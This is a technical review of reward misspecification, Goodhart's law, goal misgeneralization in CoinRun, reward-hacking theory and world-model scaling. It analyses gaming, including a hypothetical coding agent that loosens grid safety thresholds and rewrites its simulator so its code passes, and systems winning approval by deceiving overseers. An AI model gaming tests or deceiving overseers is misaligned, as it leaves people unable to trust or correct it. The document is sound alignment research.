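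The proposition contains the gradient of the bias rather than the bias itself, so a large bias need not do harm. For example, a reward that is too high by the same amount everywhere has a large bias, but over runs of fixed length it adds the same total to every policy's return, so ∇B is zero. When ∇B is not zero, the learner follows g + ∇B on average, and a small step in that direction still raises the true return as long as ∇B is shorter than g. Near the best policy for the true reward, however, g shrinks towards zero, and if ∇B does not vanish there too, the bias determines the learner's direction.

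### Data that do concern the objective

People can give a learner evidence about the true reward in several ways. They can rate outcomes, choose the better of two outcomes, demonstrate a task, or step in and correct a mistake. Suppose the thermostat's owners report their preferred temperature M times. The reports vary with a standard deviation of 2 °C, and they are also half a degree too high on average, because people mostly think to report when they feel cold. If the controller adopts the average report as its target, its expected loss becomes

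4/N + 4/M + 0.25.

With 100 observations of each kind, the loss is 0.33, compared with 1.04 for the controller with the fixed target. The reports remove most of the loss, but 0.25 of what remains comes from their bias, which more reports won't reduce.

If a model learns to predict ratings by minimising squared error, then with enough data and capacity its prediction in each situation converges to the average rating people give there. If people consistently overrate confident answers, the learned reward will too. Yudkowsky notes in item 20 that human raters make regular, predictable errors, so the best predictor of their ratings will also predict their errors. Greater capacity doesn't help, because it lets the model reproduce these errors more accurately. Learning from comparisons between pairs of outcomes has the same problem, because people who overrate a confident answer will also tend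 to prefer it to a hesitant one.

In practice, the most common remedy for a wrong objective is for people to correct it. Jin and colleagues observe that engineers often run a system and change its reward function until the behaviour looks right. Real-world results do then help correct the objective, because a person sees them and dislikes them. The Indiana researchers, for example, could have raised the three-dollar price after reading the survey replies. But this works only if someone notices the fault and has time for a second attempt. Yudkowsky doubts that either condition would hold for very capable systems, which could win approval by deceiving their overseers or do irreversible harm before anyone adjusts the objective.

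### Why behaviour underdetermines preferences

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from demonstrations of what people do, instead of relying on biased ratings. Researchers have known since Ng and Russell's work in 2000 that more than one reward can explain the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes every action equally good, so it fits any behaviour.

Some of the ambiguity, such as the scale of the reward or an added constant, is harmless. Observing behaviour in more varied environments can resolve other ambiguities. If someone always turns the heating to its maximum of 18 °C, an observer cannot tell whether they prefer 18 or 22 °C, but could find out by watching them in a house where the heating goes higher. Amin and Singh showed in 2016 that observing optimal behaviour across a sufficiently rich set of environments resolves this kind of ambiguity.

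That remedy assumes that people act optimally. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward R and a *planner* p, a function that turns any reward into a policy and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R). They prove (Theorem 1) that for any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The proof is to choose the planner that produces this policy whatever the reward is.

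Someone who sets the thermostat to 18 °C every night may like a cool bedroom and choose sensibly, may have no preference and act from habit, or may hate 18 °C and reliably choose the setting they like least. All three accounts fit the behaviour perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows both the environment and the person's policy exactly, so even unlimited further observation could not separate the accounts.

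Prediction faces a similar difficulty, since any record of the past is compatible with many futures. Scientists deal with it by preferring simple explanations, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this does not solve the problem of inferring rewards. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Any explanation of a policy must contain enough information to reproduce the policy. The "habit" account contains little else, so it is about as short as an explanation can be. A realistic account of the person, with genuine preferences and particular biases, is longer. Reversing both the reward and the planner in the realistic account gives the same behaviour with the opposite preferences, and adds only two minus signs to the description.

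When an agent does not know which reward to serve, its possible loss relative to the best policy is large. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Everitt and colleagues showing that, whatever policy the agent follows, there is some reward under which this loss is at least half the largest loss possible for any policy and reward.

The simplicity results are partly informal and depend on using a "reasonable" programming language. They also do not rule out learning preferences from behaviour if a designer adds what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, about what people want or how they plan. People evidently share many such assumptions, since they often agree about when someone is behaving irrationally. A common choice is to assume that people are noisily rational, meaning that they pick better options more often than worse ones. This assumption allows for occasional mistakes,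 but a system that relies on it will infer that someone who makes the same mistake every day wants the result. Simplicity and enough data are mostly sufficient for learning dynamics, but to learn preferences a designer must also supply a correct assumption that cannot be tested against the data.

### Language models and human values

Large language models seem to weaken claim B, because their training data consist largely of human writing. Matthew Barnett took up this point in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, written after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023. GPT-4 followed instructions and stayed within moral limits fairly well. Barnett argues that if a model can judge ordinary situations much as a thoughtful person would, then designers have something close to a usable statement of human values, which many people had expected to be very hard to obtain. He stresses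 that he is not claiming MIRI expected AI systems to fail to understand human values.

Barnett has a strong case in terms of the earlier calculation, because people's preferences influence what they write. The probability of a body of text therefore depends on what people value, and more text can improve a model's knowledge of those values. "Data about the world" includes data about people. If claim B means that data about the world contain no information about the objective, it is false for data about people.

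Critics reply that knowing human values is different from caring about them. A model that predicts text badly because it misunderstands human morality will have a higher loss, and training will correct it. But knowing what people approve of is useful for almost any goal, including deceiving them, so the correction improves the model's beliefs without fixing its aims. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett accepts that GPT-4 might understand morality without caring about it. He finds it more plausible that alignment generalises well, as many other properties of these models do, though he grants that this would not immediately make systems smarter than humans easy to align. Good conduct in familiar situations is consistent with both views, so it is limited evidence on their main disagreement, which is about the goals training tends to produce.

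Which values text contains is also disputed. People write what they claim to want and what they think others want to hear. If "human values" means what people would endorse after long, well-informed reflection, then text is another biased label for those values, though a very informative one.

Another objection is that the phrase "reality hits back" misdescribes training, because the loss function corrects the model and designers choose the loss function. If half the training examples reward good conduct, a model is penalized as much for bad conduct as for false statements. This is correct about the training procedure, which treats both kinds of example alike. However, *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* points out that almost any task improves general ability, even one its designers set up wrongly. A team that meant to train a model on weather data and used Spanish Wikipedia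 by mistake would still end up with a more knowledgeable model, but examples of good conduct have to come from people who know what they want to teach. When a system later works without supervision, failed plans continue to reveal its factual mistakes, but nothing comparable exposes a goal that differs slightly from the intended one.

Beren Millidge goes further than Barnett in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), arguing that judging outcomes is easier than bringing them about, so an AI system's grasp of values should extend to new situations better than its skills do. Checking a proof is easier than finding one, and young children know what they want long before they can get it. The reward models that score a language model's answers in training are often a small layer on top of a much larger network, and work well with little effort. A system that only judges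 outcomes can also be cautious and treat unfamiliar ones as bad, while a system that has to act in an uncertain world needs to explore it.

Some evidence from Timor and colleagues fits this view. In a synthetic control problem, ten times as many samples cut the error of the learned reward to about a ninth of its earlier value, but cut the error of the learned dynamics only to about four-fifths. A reward is a single number, whereas the next state consists of many. The objective can therefore be learned faster than the dynamics.

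However, the reward labels in that experiment were correct. A proof checker is reliable because the rules of logic settle what counts as a proof, and with wrong rules it would pass bad proofs just as consistently. A small reward layer can learn that raters like flattery as easily as that they like accuracy. Millidge's arguments give good reason to expect low estimation error in a learned objective, but they don't address systematic error in the labels. He leaves open which values to instil and how to instil them in systems that act partly without explicit planning. He also accepts that a learned reward may have weak points that a policy could find by optimising against the reward without restraint.

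### CoinRun and the correction of learned goals

CoinRun, a simple video game, offers a direct test of whether more data can correct a goal that has formed inside a trained system. The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end. The reward was correct, with 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still handled the obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It had apparently learned to go right, which worked just as well in training.

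More levels of the same kind do not correct a wrong goal. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels collected the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. All 100,000 levels were equally consistent with "get the coin" and "go right", so the amount of data did not affect which goal the agent learned.

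Data that separate the two goals can correct the learned one. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour, and higher proportions improved it further. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level, and their agent then found coins anywhere. These results count against a strong reading of Yudkowsky's argument, in which nothing in ordinary training pushes a learned goal back towards the intended one.

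How much variety an agent needs in training depends on the task. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, then let the cheese appear in a larger and larger region around that corner. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though the corner had become an imperfect guide to where the cheese was. Designers also have to think of which feature to vary. In another maze, the target was always a yellow diagonal line. When the agent was then tested with a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. The training reward was consistent with either choice, so only the designer could know whether this was a mistake. Langosco and colleagues compare the problem to the ambiguity of rewards in inverse reinforcement learning.

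*CoinRun* also describes an agent that corrected its goal without new reward information. The agent used ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation) and kept learning in the levels with moved coins, although it never received a reward there. Those levels alone could not have identified the coin as the right goal, so ACE presumably contains an assumption about how to extend a goal to new situations, and that assumption was a good one in this case.

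In the experiments with more varied training levels, the reward was always for getting the coin, so the variety moved the agent's goal towards what the designer wanted. If the designer had mistakenly rewarded reaching the end of the level instead, the agent would have learned more firmly from the same levels that coins do not matter.

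## Theory: what stronger optimisation does to a wrong objective

Claim C is that stronger optimisation makes a wrong objective more harmful. Whether this is true depends on how the proxy differs from the true reward, and the claim holds in only one of two small examples.

### A noisy score

Suppose an agent must choose one of n options. Each option has a true value V, but the agent sees only a proxy score U = V + X, where X is an error independent of V. Both V and X are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The agent takes the option with the highest score, so a larger n means more optimisation pressure.

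Because V and X vary equally, an option's expected true value is half its score. The best of 10 options scores 2.18 on average, so its expected true value is 1.09. The best of 1,000 scores 4.58, so its expected true value is 2.29. The proxy gap is the other half of the score, so it also grows from 1.09 to 2.29. Each increase in n makes the score overstate the agent's performance by more, but it also improves that performance. An agent that could see V directly would get 3.24 from 1,000 options, so the noise lowers the true value the agent gets.

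This changes if extreme errors are more common. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential function. Suppose X follows Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which looks like a bell curve in the middle but has heavy tails. An option that scores 3 then has an average true value of about 1, one that scores 10 about 0.4, and one that scores 20 about 0.2. True values are almost never near 10, so a score of 10 almost always comes from a large error and gives little information about V. With 1,000 options, the best score is typically a little above 10, and the agent does worse than it would with 10 options.

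Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove general versions of both results. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected true value of options above a threshold returns to the average of all options as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is thin enough and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also find that whether over-optimising a measure is useless or harmful depends on the tail of the error. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes the harmful case as one in which further optimisation lowers the expected value of the goal. The t-distribution example fits this description, although the agent never does worse than picking at random.

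AI developers often limit optimisation pressure with a penalty on the KL divergence between the trained policy and the one it started from. Kwa and colleagues show that this penalty may fail when errors in the score are heavy-tailed. A policy can copy the starting policy nearly all the time but rarely produce an output with an enormous error. If it does so with probability of about c/t, where t is the size of the error, the average score rises by about c however large t is. The KL divergence shrinks towards zero as t grows, so the penalty becomes negligible, and the true value need not improve.

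To see which case real reward models resemble, Kwa and colleagues used two open ones to score 30,000 random strings of text and 16,000 strings from a chat model. The scores mostly looked close to normally distributed. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 from the chat model, but would gain less than 0.03 in average reward. This suggests light tails in these two models, but light tails guarantee a good outcome only if the errors are independent of true value, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that they are. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) analyses a case in which large errors tend to occur where the true value is low. Optimisation then drives the true value towards zero, and does so faster when the error has a lighter tail.

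### A score that works only up to a point

In the other example, a heating controller earns one point for each kilowatt-hour of heating it moves from the expensive evening to the cheap afternoon. Call this amount x. The occupants like the savings but dislike the overheated afternoons, which cost them 0.1x² points of comfort. The proxy reward is x and the true reward is

x − 0.1x².

The controller moves as much heating as it can. If it can move 5 kilowatt-hours, the true reward is 2.5, the highest possible. At 10 the true reward is 0, and at 12 it is −2.4, although the proxy reward is more than double its value at 5.

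A better dynamics model can lead the controller to move 12 kilowatt-hours instead of 5. Suppose the early model overestimates how fast the house loses heat. It predicts that anything beyond 5 kilowatt-hours will leak away before the evening, so the planner stops there. After another winter of data, the model correctly predicts that the walls hold the heat, and the planner moves 12. The objective hasn't changed, but the early model's error had happened to protect the occupants by preventing the extreme outcome.

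A better model still helps under this objective as long as the proxy return rises by more than the proxy gap. Below 5 kilowatt-hours, moving more heat adds less discomfort than it saves, so going from 2 to 4 raises the true reward from 1.6 to 2.4. A better model can also make the results more reliable. If the controller aims for m and the amount it moves varies around m with a standard deviation of s, the expected true reward is

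m − 0.1(m² + s²).

With an aim of 5 and a standard deviation of 3, the true reward is 1.6, and removing the variation raises it to 2.5. If the new model removes the variation but also raises the aim to 8, the true reward is again 1.6, and any higher aim leaves the occupants worse off than they were with the poor model.

Poor prediction also can't be relied on to restrain the planner, because it does so only when the model is pessimistic about extreme plans. If the model had underestimated heat loss, the planner would have moved 12 kilowatt-hours from the start, giving the occupants a hot afternoon and a cold evening. Planners are also prone to act on optimistic errors like this one because of model exploitation. A fixed limit on x would protect the occupants more reliably.

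Both examples illustrate *Goodhart's law*. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when someone uses them for control. The popular version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind the law in 2018, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) discusses them.

The noisy score is an example of *regressional* Goodhart, in which the proxy is imperfectly correlated with the goal, as height is with basketball ability. *Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest form to deal with, since Bayes' rule shows how far to discount the score. In the example with normal errors, halving every score closes the proxy gap but leaves the ranking, and therefore the agent's choice, unchanged. The heating example is one of *extremal* Goodhart, in which optimisation goes beyond the range where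 proxy and goal rise together. This form is harder to anticipate because the proxy may work well in every situation anyone has tested.

In *causal* Goodhart, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but raising the proxy does not raise the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which measured how true performance changes as optimisation increases, gives the example of answer length. Informative answers may be both longer and better, but selecting for length need not make answers more informative. In *adversarial* Goodhart, the policy manipulates the proxy. According to the paper, its models are too weak to do this, and its measured curves may not hold for more capable ones.

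### Why almost every proxy can mislead

Claim C would pose no danger if the proxy were unhackable, meaning that raising its return could never lower the true return. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) shows that such proxies are very rare. In its example, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the robot gets 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, the proxy is unhackable, provided the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If it gets a point only for the attic, the proxy is hackable, because the robot prefers cleaning the attic alone to cleaning both other rooms, while the owner prefers the reverse.

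When the robot can also choose at random, the seemingly safe proxy that gives points for the attic and the bedroom becomes hackable. One policy cleans the attic with 60% probability and does nothing else, which earns 0.6 points under both the proxy and the true reward. Another cleans the attic with 50% probability and always cleans the kitchen, which earns 0.5 points under the proxy but 1.5 under the true reward. Switching from the second policy to the first therefore raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward.

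Skalse and colleagues prove that, in every environment with finitely many states and actions, if an agent can use any stochastic policy, a proxy and a true reward are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. This follows because return is linear in how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there, with later visits discounted. By randomising, an agent can shift these visit counts slightly in any direction the environment allows. Outside those two cases, some shift raises one return and lowers the other. This remains true among policies with nearly the highest proxy return, because small shifts are still possible there. If the agent can choose only from a finite set of policies, and their visit counts are not all the same, a useful unhackable proxy always exists.

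This result is weaker evidence of harm than it seems, because it compares all pairs of policies, including pairs where training would never move from one to the other. If a cleaning robot starts by doing nothing and learns to maximise its points for the attic and bedroom, it cleans both rooms and the owner is better off. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict, since it counts a proxy as hackable even if the only troubling policy has a low proxy return and a high true return, and an agent is unlikely to find such a policy. They add that a hackable proxy is far from guaranteed to be hacked.

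*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a less strict definition from Laidlaw and colleagues. For a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy, hacking means that the policy with the highest proxy return has a lower true return than the reference policy. If the reference policy is to move no heating, the heating controller hacks its proxy only when it can move more than 10 kilowatt-hours, so the fall in true reward from 2.5 to 0 before that point does not count as hacking.

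### When the proxy leaves something out

Objectives often reward only some of the things people care about. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask when optimising such an incomplete proxy is bound to do harm. They model the world as a set of attributes, all of which people value. Because resources are limited, one attribute can eventually rise only if another falls.

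Their example is a content recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true utility is the sum of these four attributes, whose squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose these start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, which gives a utility of 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, utility rises to 20, when all four attributes are at 5. After that, diversity and well-being lose more than revenue and engagement gain. If no attribute can fall below zero, the system ends with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each and diversity and well-being at zero. Utility is then about 14.1, lower than at the start.

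Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the outcome can be far worse than this. Under two conditions, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes true utility below any given level. The first is that a large enough change to the world in any direction is either impossible or undesirable, which can result from diminishing returns to each attribute or from rising costs. The second is that an omitted attribute can fall far enough to cause such a loss, which the floor of zero prevented in the example. The theorem also assumes that the agent eventually raises the proxy as high as possible. While a system still has waste to eliminate, it may be able to raise its proxy without sacrificing anything else, and a better dynamics model can then help everyone.

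Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine two remedies. If the agent keeps every omitted attribute constant and the proxy measures the value of the others correctly, every gain in the proxy also raises true utility. This requires the agent to know what it must leave alone, which may be nearly as hard as listing everything people value. Alternatively, people can revise the proxy as the world changes, so that it includes the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they require. If the agent wastes no resources, small enough steps towards such a proxy raise true utility. Without that assumption, an agent might destroy a large amount of something valuable for a tiny proxy gain, and the best outcome people can guarantee is the one they get by switching it off immediately.

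### Why the true return can turn down

Optimising a proxy reward often raises the true return at first and lowers it later, even though both returns are linear in the policy's discounted visit counts. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains this geometrically. If each policy is represented by its visit counts, the possible policies form a solid shape with flat sides, and each reward function defines a direction in which its return rises fastest. The angle between the proxy reward's direction and the true reward's direction measures how much the two rewards disagree.

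A simple case has only two visit counts, x and y, measured as changes from the starting policy. The environment allows x + y to be at most 2 and y to be at least −1. The proxy return is x, and the true return is x + 2y. An optimiser that takes the steepest path first raises x alone until it reaches x = 2 and y = 0, which raises the true return from 0 to 2. To raise x further, it has to move along the boundary x + y = 2, lowering y by one unit for each unit it adds to x. It ends at x = 3 and y = −1, where the proxy return is 3 but the true return is only 1.

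Here the proxy and true directions are 63° apart. If the true return is x + y/2 instead, the angle is 27°, and the same slide raises the true return from 2 to 2.5. A fall in true return is therefore less likely when the angle is small. It becomes more likely with further optimisation, because each stretch of the steepest path gains proxy return more slowly than the last and so points further from the proxy direction. At the boundary, the true return can change from rising to falling even though neither reward function changes.

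To measure how often this happens, Karwowski and colleagues generated gridworlds, random environments and branching trees. They made proxies by mixing a randomly drawn true reward with another random reward in different proportions, then optimised each proxy with increasing pressure. Their method used the environment's actual transition probabilities, so model exploitation cannot explain the results. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the true return peaked and then fell. The fall therefore does not require a specially designed example, but its frequency depends on how the researchers mixed the rewards. Proxies written by engineers may be better than random mixtures on average, or may have flaws that are easier to exploit.

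Agents that gave most weight to near-term reward had milder falls. In the Brussels house, by contrast, planning further ahead might have led to more heating, so a longer horizon could help or harm.

The geometry also gives a stopping rule. Given an upper bound θ on the angle between proxy and true reward, optimisation should stop when the proxy gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's reward vector. That length is 1 in the example, so the threshold is sin θ. The first stretch gains 1 per unit, and the slide gains 1 over a distance of √2, or 0.71 per unit. If θ is 63°, the threshold is 0.89 and optimisation stops at the boundary. If θ is 27°, the threshold is 0.45 and optimisation continues.

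The rule prevented every fall in the experiments, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It loses reward because it guards against every possible true reward within the given angle. In the example, a true return of x − 2y is also 63° from the proxy, but the slide would raise it from 2 to 5, and stopping early would lose that gain. The rule also requires a known upper limit on the angle. If the actual angle is larger, the agent may do as badly as one that never stops early. Estimating the angle requires evidence about the true reward, such as expert judgement, which transition data alone do not supply.

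### Perfect predictions with a fixed objective

The most direct analysis of the asymmetry argument takes claim A to its limit by assuming that the agent knows the environment. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how good a proxy would then have to be. They study objectives that depend only on outcomes, not on the actions that led to them. A designer has a true reward between −1 and 1 for each outcome and gives the agent a proxy. The agent then learns how likely each outcome is under each policy and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

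Marklund and colleagues compare this agent with two others. The first follows an uninformed policy, meaning one chosen without any knowledge of the environment or the true reward. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. V₀ is the true return of the best uninformed policy. The second agent knows the environment perfectly but maximises a reward unrelated to what the designer wants. A superintelligent robot of this kind might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. V̄ is the best expected true return from maximising such a reward, and they assume it is close to zero and far below V₀. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V† between V̄ and V₀.

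Theorem 1 gives the minimum amount of information that the proxy must contain about the true reward to avoid catastrophe:

I(true reward; proxy) ≥ (1/p) × D(V†, V̄ + σ̄/2).

I is the *mutual information* between the two rewards, the number of bits that knowing one reveals about the other. D is the KL divergence between two biased coins that come up heads with the two given probabilities, and σ̄ is the standard deviation of true reward when the agent maximises the best unrelated reward. Finally, p is the probability, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent can bring about the most attainable outcome if it tries.

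D grows as good outcomes become rarer and harder to identify. The factor 1/p is there because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes the environment will allow. The agent goes down the proxy's ranking until it finds an outcome it can achieve. If only one outcome in a million is achievable, the agent may have to go down about a million places, so the designer has to ensure that most of those outcomes are safe.

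Suppose V† is 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.001. Then D is about 4 bits. The proxy needs at least 4 million bits of information about the true reward if p is one in a million, and at least 4 billion if p is one in a billion. A person's choice between two outcomes conveys at most one bit, so a designer with no other source of information would need at least one comparison per bit. Collecting 4 million comparisons may be achievable, but collecting 4 billion would be very difficult.

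Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be much larger. For a coding agent, an outcome is the entire record of future requests, data and test results, and describing one might take terabytes. They imagine a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for few outages and for passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them and rewrites the simulator so that its code still passes, which could lead to a severe blackout. An agent taking random actions would probably not get a change accepted. The designer could fix either loophole after finding it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many to find in advance.

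Their Theorem 3, which they call "Goldilocks' Law", shows that limited capability can turn even a poor proxy into a useful one. The agent now chooses a probability distribution P over policies that maximises

λ × expected proxy return − KL divergence from P₀,

where P₀ is an even mixture of the best uninformed policies and λ measures optimisation pressure. At λ = 0 the agent uses P₀ and earns V₀. A small increase in λ raises the true return if the proxy and true returns of the policies in P₀ are positively correlated. The theorem says that, however little information the designer can communicate, there is some proxy and some λ above zero for which the agent beats V₀, as long as the policies in P₀ sometimes differ in true return. It does not say how to find that λ. Too much pressure leads back to catastrophe, and the designer may have no way to measure the true return at which to stop.

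### Which assumptions carry the result

Uninformed policies are not always safe. An untrained controller in the Indiana house could let the pipes freeze, and an untrained driver is likely to crash. In such cases V₀ is low, and V† cannot exceed V₀, so an agent can stay above the threshold and still perform badly. The assumption that uninformed policies are safe is more plausible for an agent in the electricity company's software, because that agent has to be competent before it can change anything important.

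Theorem 1 also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about other blackouts. People generalise better than that. Theorem 2 divides outcomes into groups and assumes that all outcomes in a group have the same reward. The designer now has to specify the value of each group, and p becomes the probability that the agent can reach at least one outcome in a given group. Marklund and colleagues argue that this may help little, because similar outcomes tend to be reachable in the same circumstances. In the extreme case, the agent can reach either every outcome in a group or none of them, and p is the same as before.

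However, the requirement almost disappears if attainability varies independently within groups. Suppose each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable and each group has a million outcomes. The agent can then reach at least one outcome in a given group about 63% of the time, so 1/p falls from a million to about 1.6. "The grid stays on and nobody is hurt" covers a vast number of outcomes, and a capable agent could presumably reach some of them in most circumstances. Whether a safe objective needs a prohibitive amount of information depends largely on whether people can describe what they want in broad categories that the agent understands correctly.

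Designers may also have more information than comparisons provide. Human writing contains a great deal about what people value, as Barnett's argument about GPT-4 suggests, and a reward model built on a language model can draw on it. This information counts towards the requirement only if it affects the proxy. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), emphasises how much current training methods leave out when they reduce human preferences, judgements by other AI systems and automatic checks to simple scores. A checker that looks only at the final answer, for example, may give the same score to a valid proof and a made-up argument. The survey concludes that reward hacking inevitably results from optimising such compressed scores, but this remains a hypothesis. The noisy score also loses information about true value, but the agent can go on optimising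 it without harm if the errors are light-tailed and independent.

Current systems are also further from the theorem's ideal agent than its coding example suggests. They don't know their environments perfectly, and developers often limit optimisation pressure by penalising divergence from the starting policy or stopping training early. Marklund and colleagues note that companies often deploy systems with frozen parameters, which do not explicitly maximise the training reward when they act. The theorem does not cover such systems, though some researchers worry that they may still behave as if pursuing an objective.

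Finally, the theorem assumes that the designer must settle on a proxy before the agent learns about its environment. In practice, people can correct an agent as it works, and the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of. This reduces what the designer must specify in advance, but Marklund and colleagues leave open when it would be enough to prevent catastrophe. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, revising the proxy is guaranteed to help only if the agent changes the world slowly compared with the time people need to react. A better dynamics model could make that condition harder to meet, since an agent that needs less trial and error can make large changes sooner.

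## Experiments on learned dynamics models

In theory, dynamics error falls as data grow, but the rate has to be measured experimentally. Timor and colleagues measured how fast both dynamics error and reward error fall in the same artificial environment.

### Learning curves for dynamics and reward

The environment consists of two small neural networks with fixed random weights. One computes the next state from a state of 12 numbers and an action of 4, and the other computes the reward. For sample sizes N from 2,000 to 200,000, Timor and colleagues trained two fresh networks, one to predict the next state and one to predict the reward, and repeated this 100 times at each size. The average squared errors on 5,000 held-out transitions followed

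ε_dyn = 0.34 × N^(−0.11) and ε_rew = 90.4 × N^(−0.96).

Ten times as much data cuts the reward error by about 89% but the dynamics error by only about 22%. Halving the reward error takes about twice as much data, while halving the dynamics error takes roughly 500 times as much.

The difference may come partly from the experiment's design, as well as from a state containing more numbers than a reward. The environment squashes each number in the next state to between −1 and 1, but the network that learns the dynamics has no such step, so it cannot match the environment exactly. More data would not remove the resulting approximation error, so the error curve levels off, which lowers the exponent. In 30 simpler control problems, Timor and colleagues found exponents close to 1 for both dynamics and reward, so the large gap is a finding about one environment and one kind of network.

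These results don't contradict claim B, because every reward label was correct. Suppose instead that the labels came from raters who are off by 0.1, too high in some states and too low in others, and that the network learns their ratings as easily as it learned the true reward. The network's squared error then cannot fall below 0.01. The table gives the errors that the fitted curves imply, with this bias added in the last column.

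| Samples | Dynamics error | Reward error, correct labels | Reward error, biased labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.147 | 0.061 | 0.071 |
| 20,000 | 0.114 | 0.0067 | 0.017 |
| 200,000 | 0.089 | 0.0007 | 0.011 |

Dynamics and reward errors are in different units, so only their rates of decline can be compared. With correct labels, the reward is clearly easier to learn than the dynamics here.

### Larger world models

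Researchers often call a dynamics model of a rich environment, typically one an agent sees through a camera, a *world model*. In *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models*, Pearce, Rashid and colleagues (2024) trained such models on 8.6 years of human play in *Bleeding Edge*, a multiplayer combat game. The models are transformers, the type of neural network used in language models, and they predict the next image from past images and controller inputs. A separate network divides each image into 256 or 540 discrete pieces called tokens.

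The prediction loss fell smoothly with training compute, as it does for language models. With 256 tokens per image, the best model size grew as compute to the power 0.49 and the best amount of data as compute to the power 0.51, so with ten times the compute, both should be about three times larger. With 540 tokens the exponents were 0.62 and 0.37, which favours larger models. These exponents describe how to divide compute between model size and data, not how fast error falls. Pearce and colleagues also trained an 894-million-parameter model with ten times the compute used to fit the curves, and its loss came close to the value the curves predicted. They measured only the loss and the quality of the generated video, so the study supports claim A for prediction but does not test control.

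*Training in imagination* means training a policy inside a world model instead of in the real environment. Timor and colleagues cite Dreamer 3 and Dreamer 4 as recent state-of-the-art examples. Dreamer 3 handles many control tasks with a single configuration but trains a separate model for each environment. Dreamer 4 learns long tasks from recorded data, using a transformer that can predict ahead in steps of varying length, which makes it fast enough to simulate complex scenes in real time. Both learn to predict rewards along with the dynamics, and their developers tune the two parts together. Their success is good evidence that training in imagination works, but it does not show how much of the remaining error comes from predicting rewards and how much from predicting dynamics.

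The most extensive evidence on both prediction and control comes from robotics. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, trained models of 22 million to 8 billion parameters on 15,022 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot. The models do not predict pixels. A fixed network first compresses each image into *latent* features, a numerical summary of the scene, and the model predicts how these features change when the robot acts. Zholus and colleagues measured the average error over nine predicted steps in scenes the models had not seen. They fitted it with

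L(C) = E + A × C^(α − γ ln C),

where C is the training compute, measured in arithmetic operations, and E is the error that remains however large C becomes. On real-robot data, α is 1.91 and γ is 0.023. According to this curve, going from 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations removes about 46% of the error above E, and going on to 10²² removes about 58% of what is left. The curve was fitted to models of up to 2 billion parameters, and it predicted the errors of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models better than an ordinary power law did.

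The fitted irreducible error, E, is large, at about 0.22 on the real-robot data and 0.17 in simulation, and Zholus and colleagues conclude that their models are close to saturation with the current data and training budget. E fell when they trained the models to predict ten steps ahead instead of two and added sharper images. Some of the "irreducible" error therefore came from the training method, which more compute alone would not have changed.

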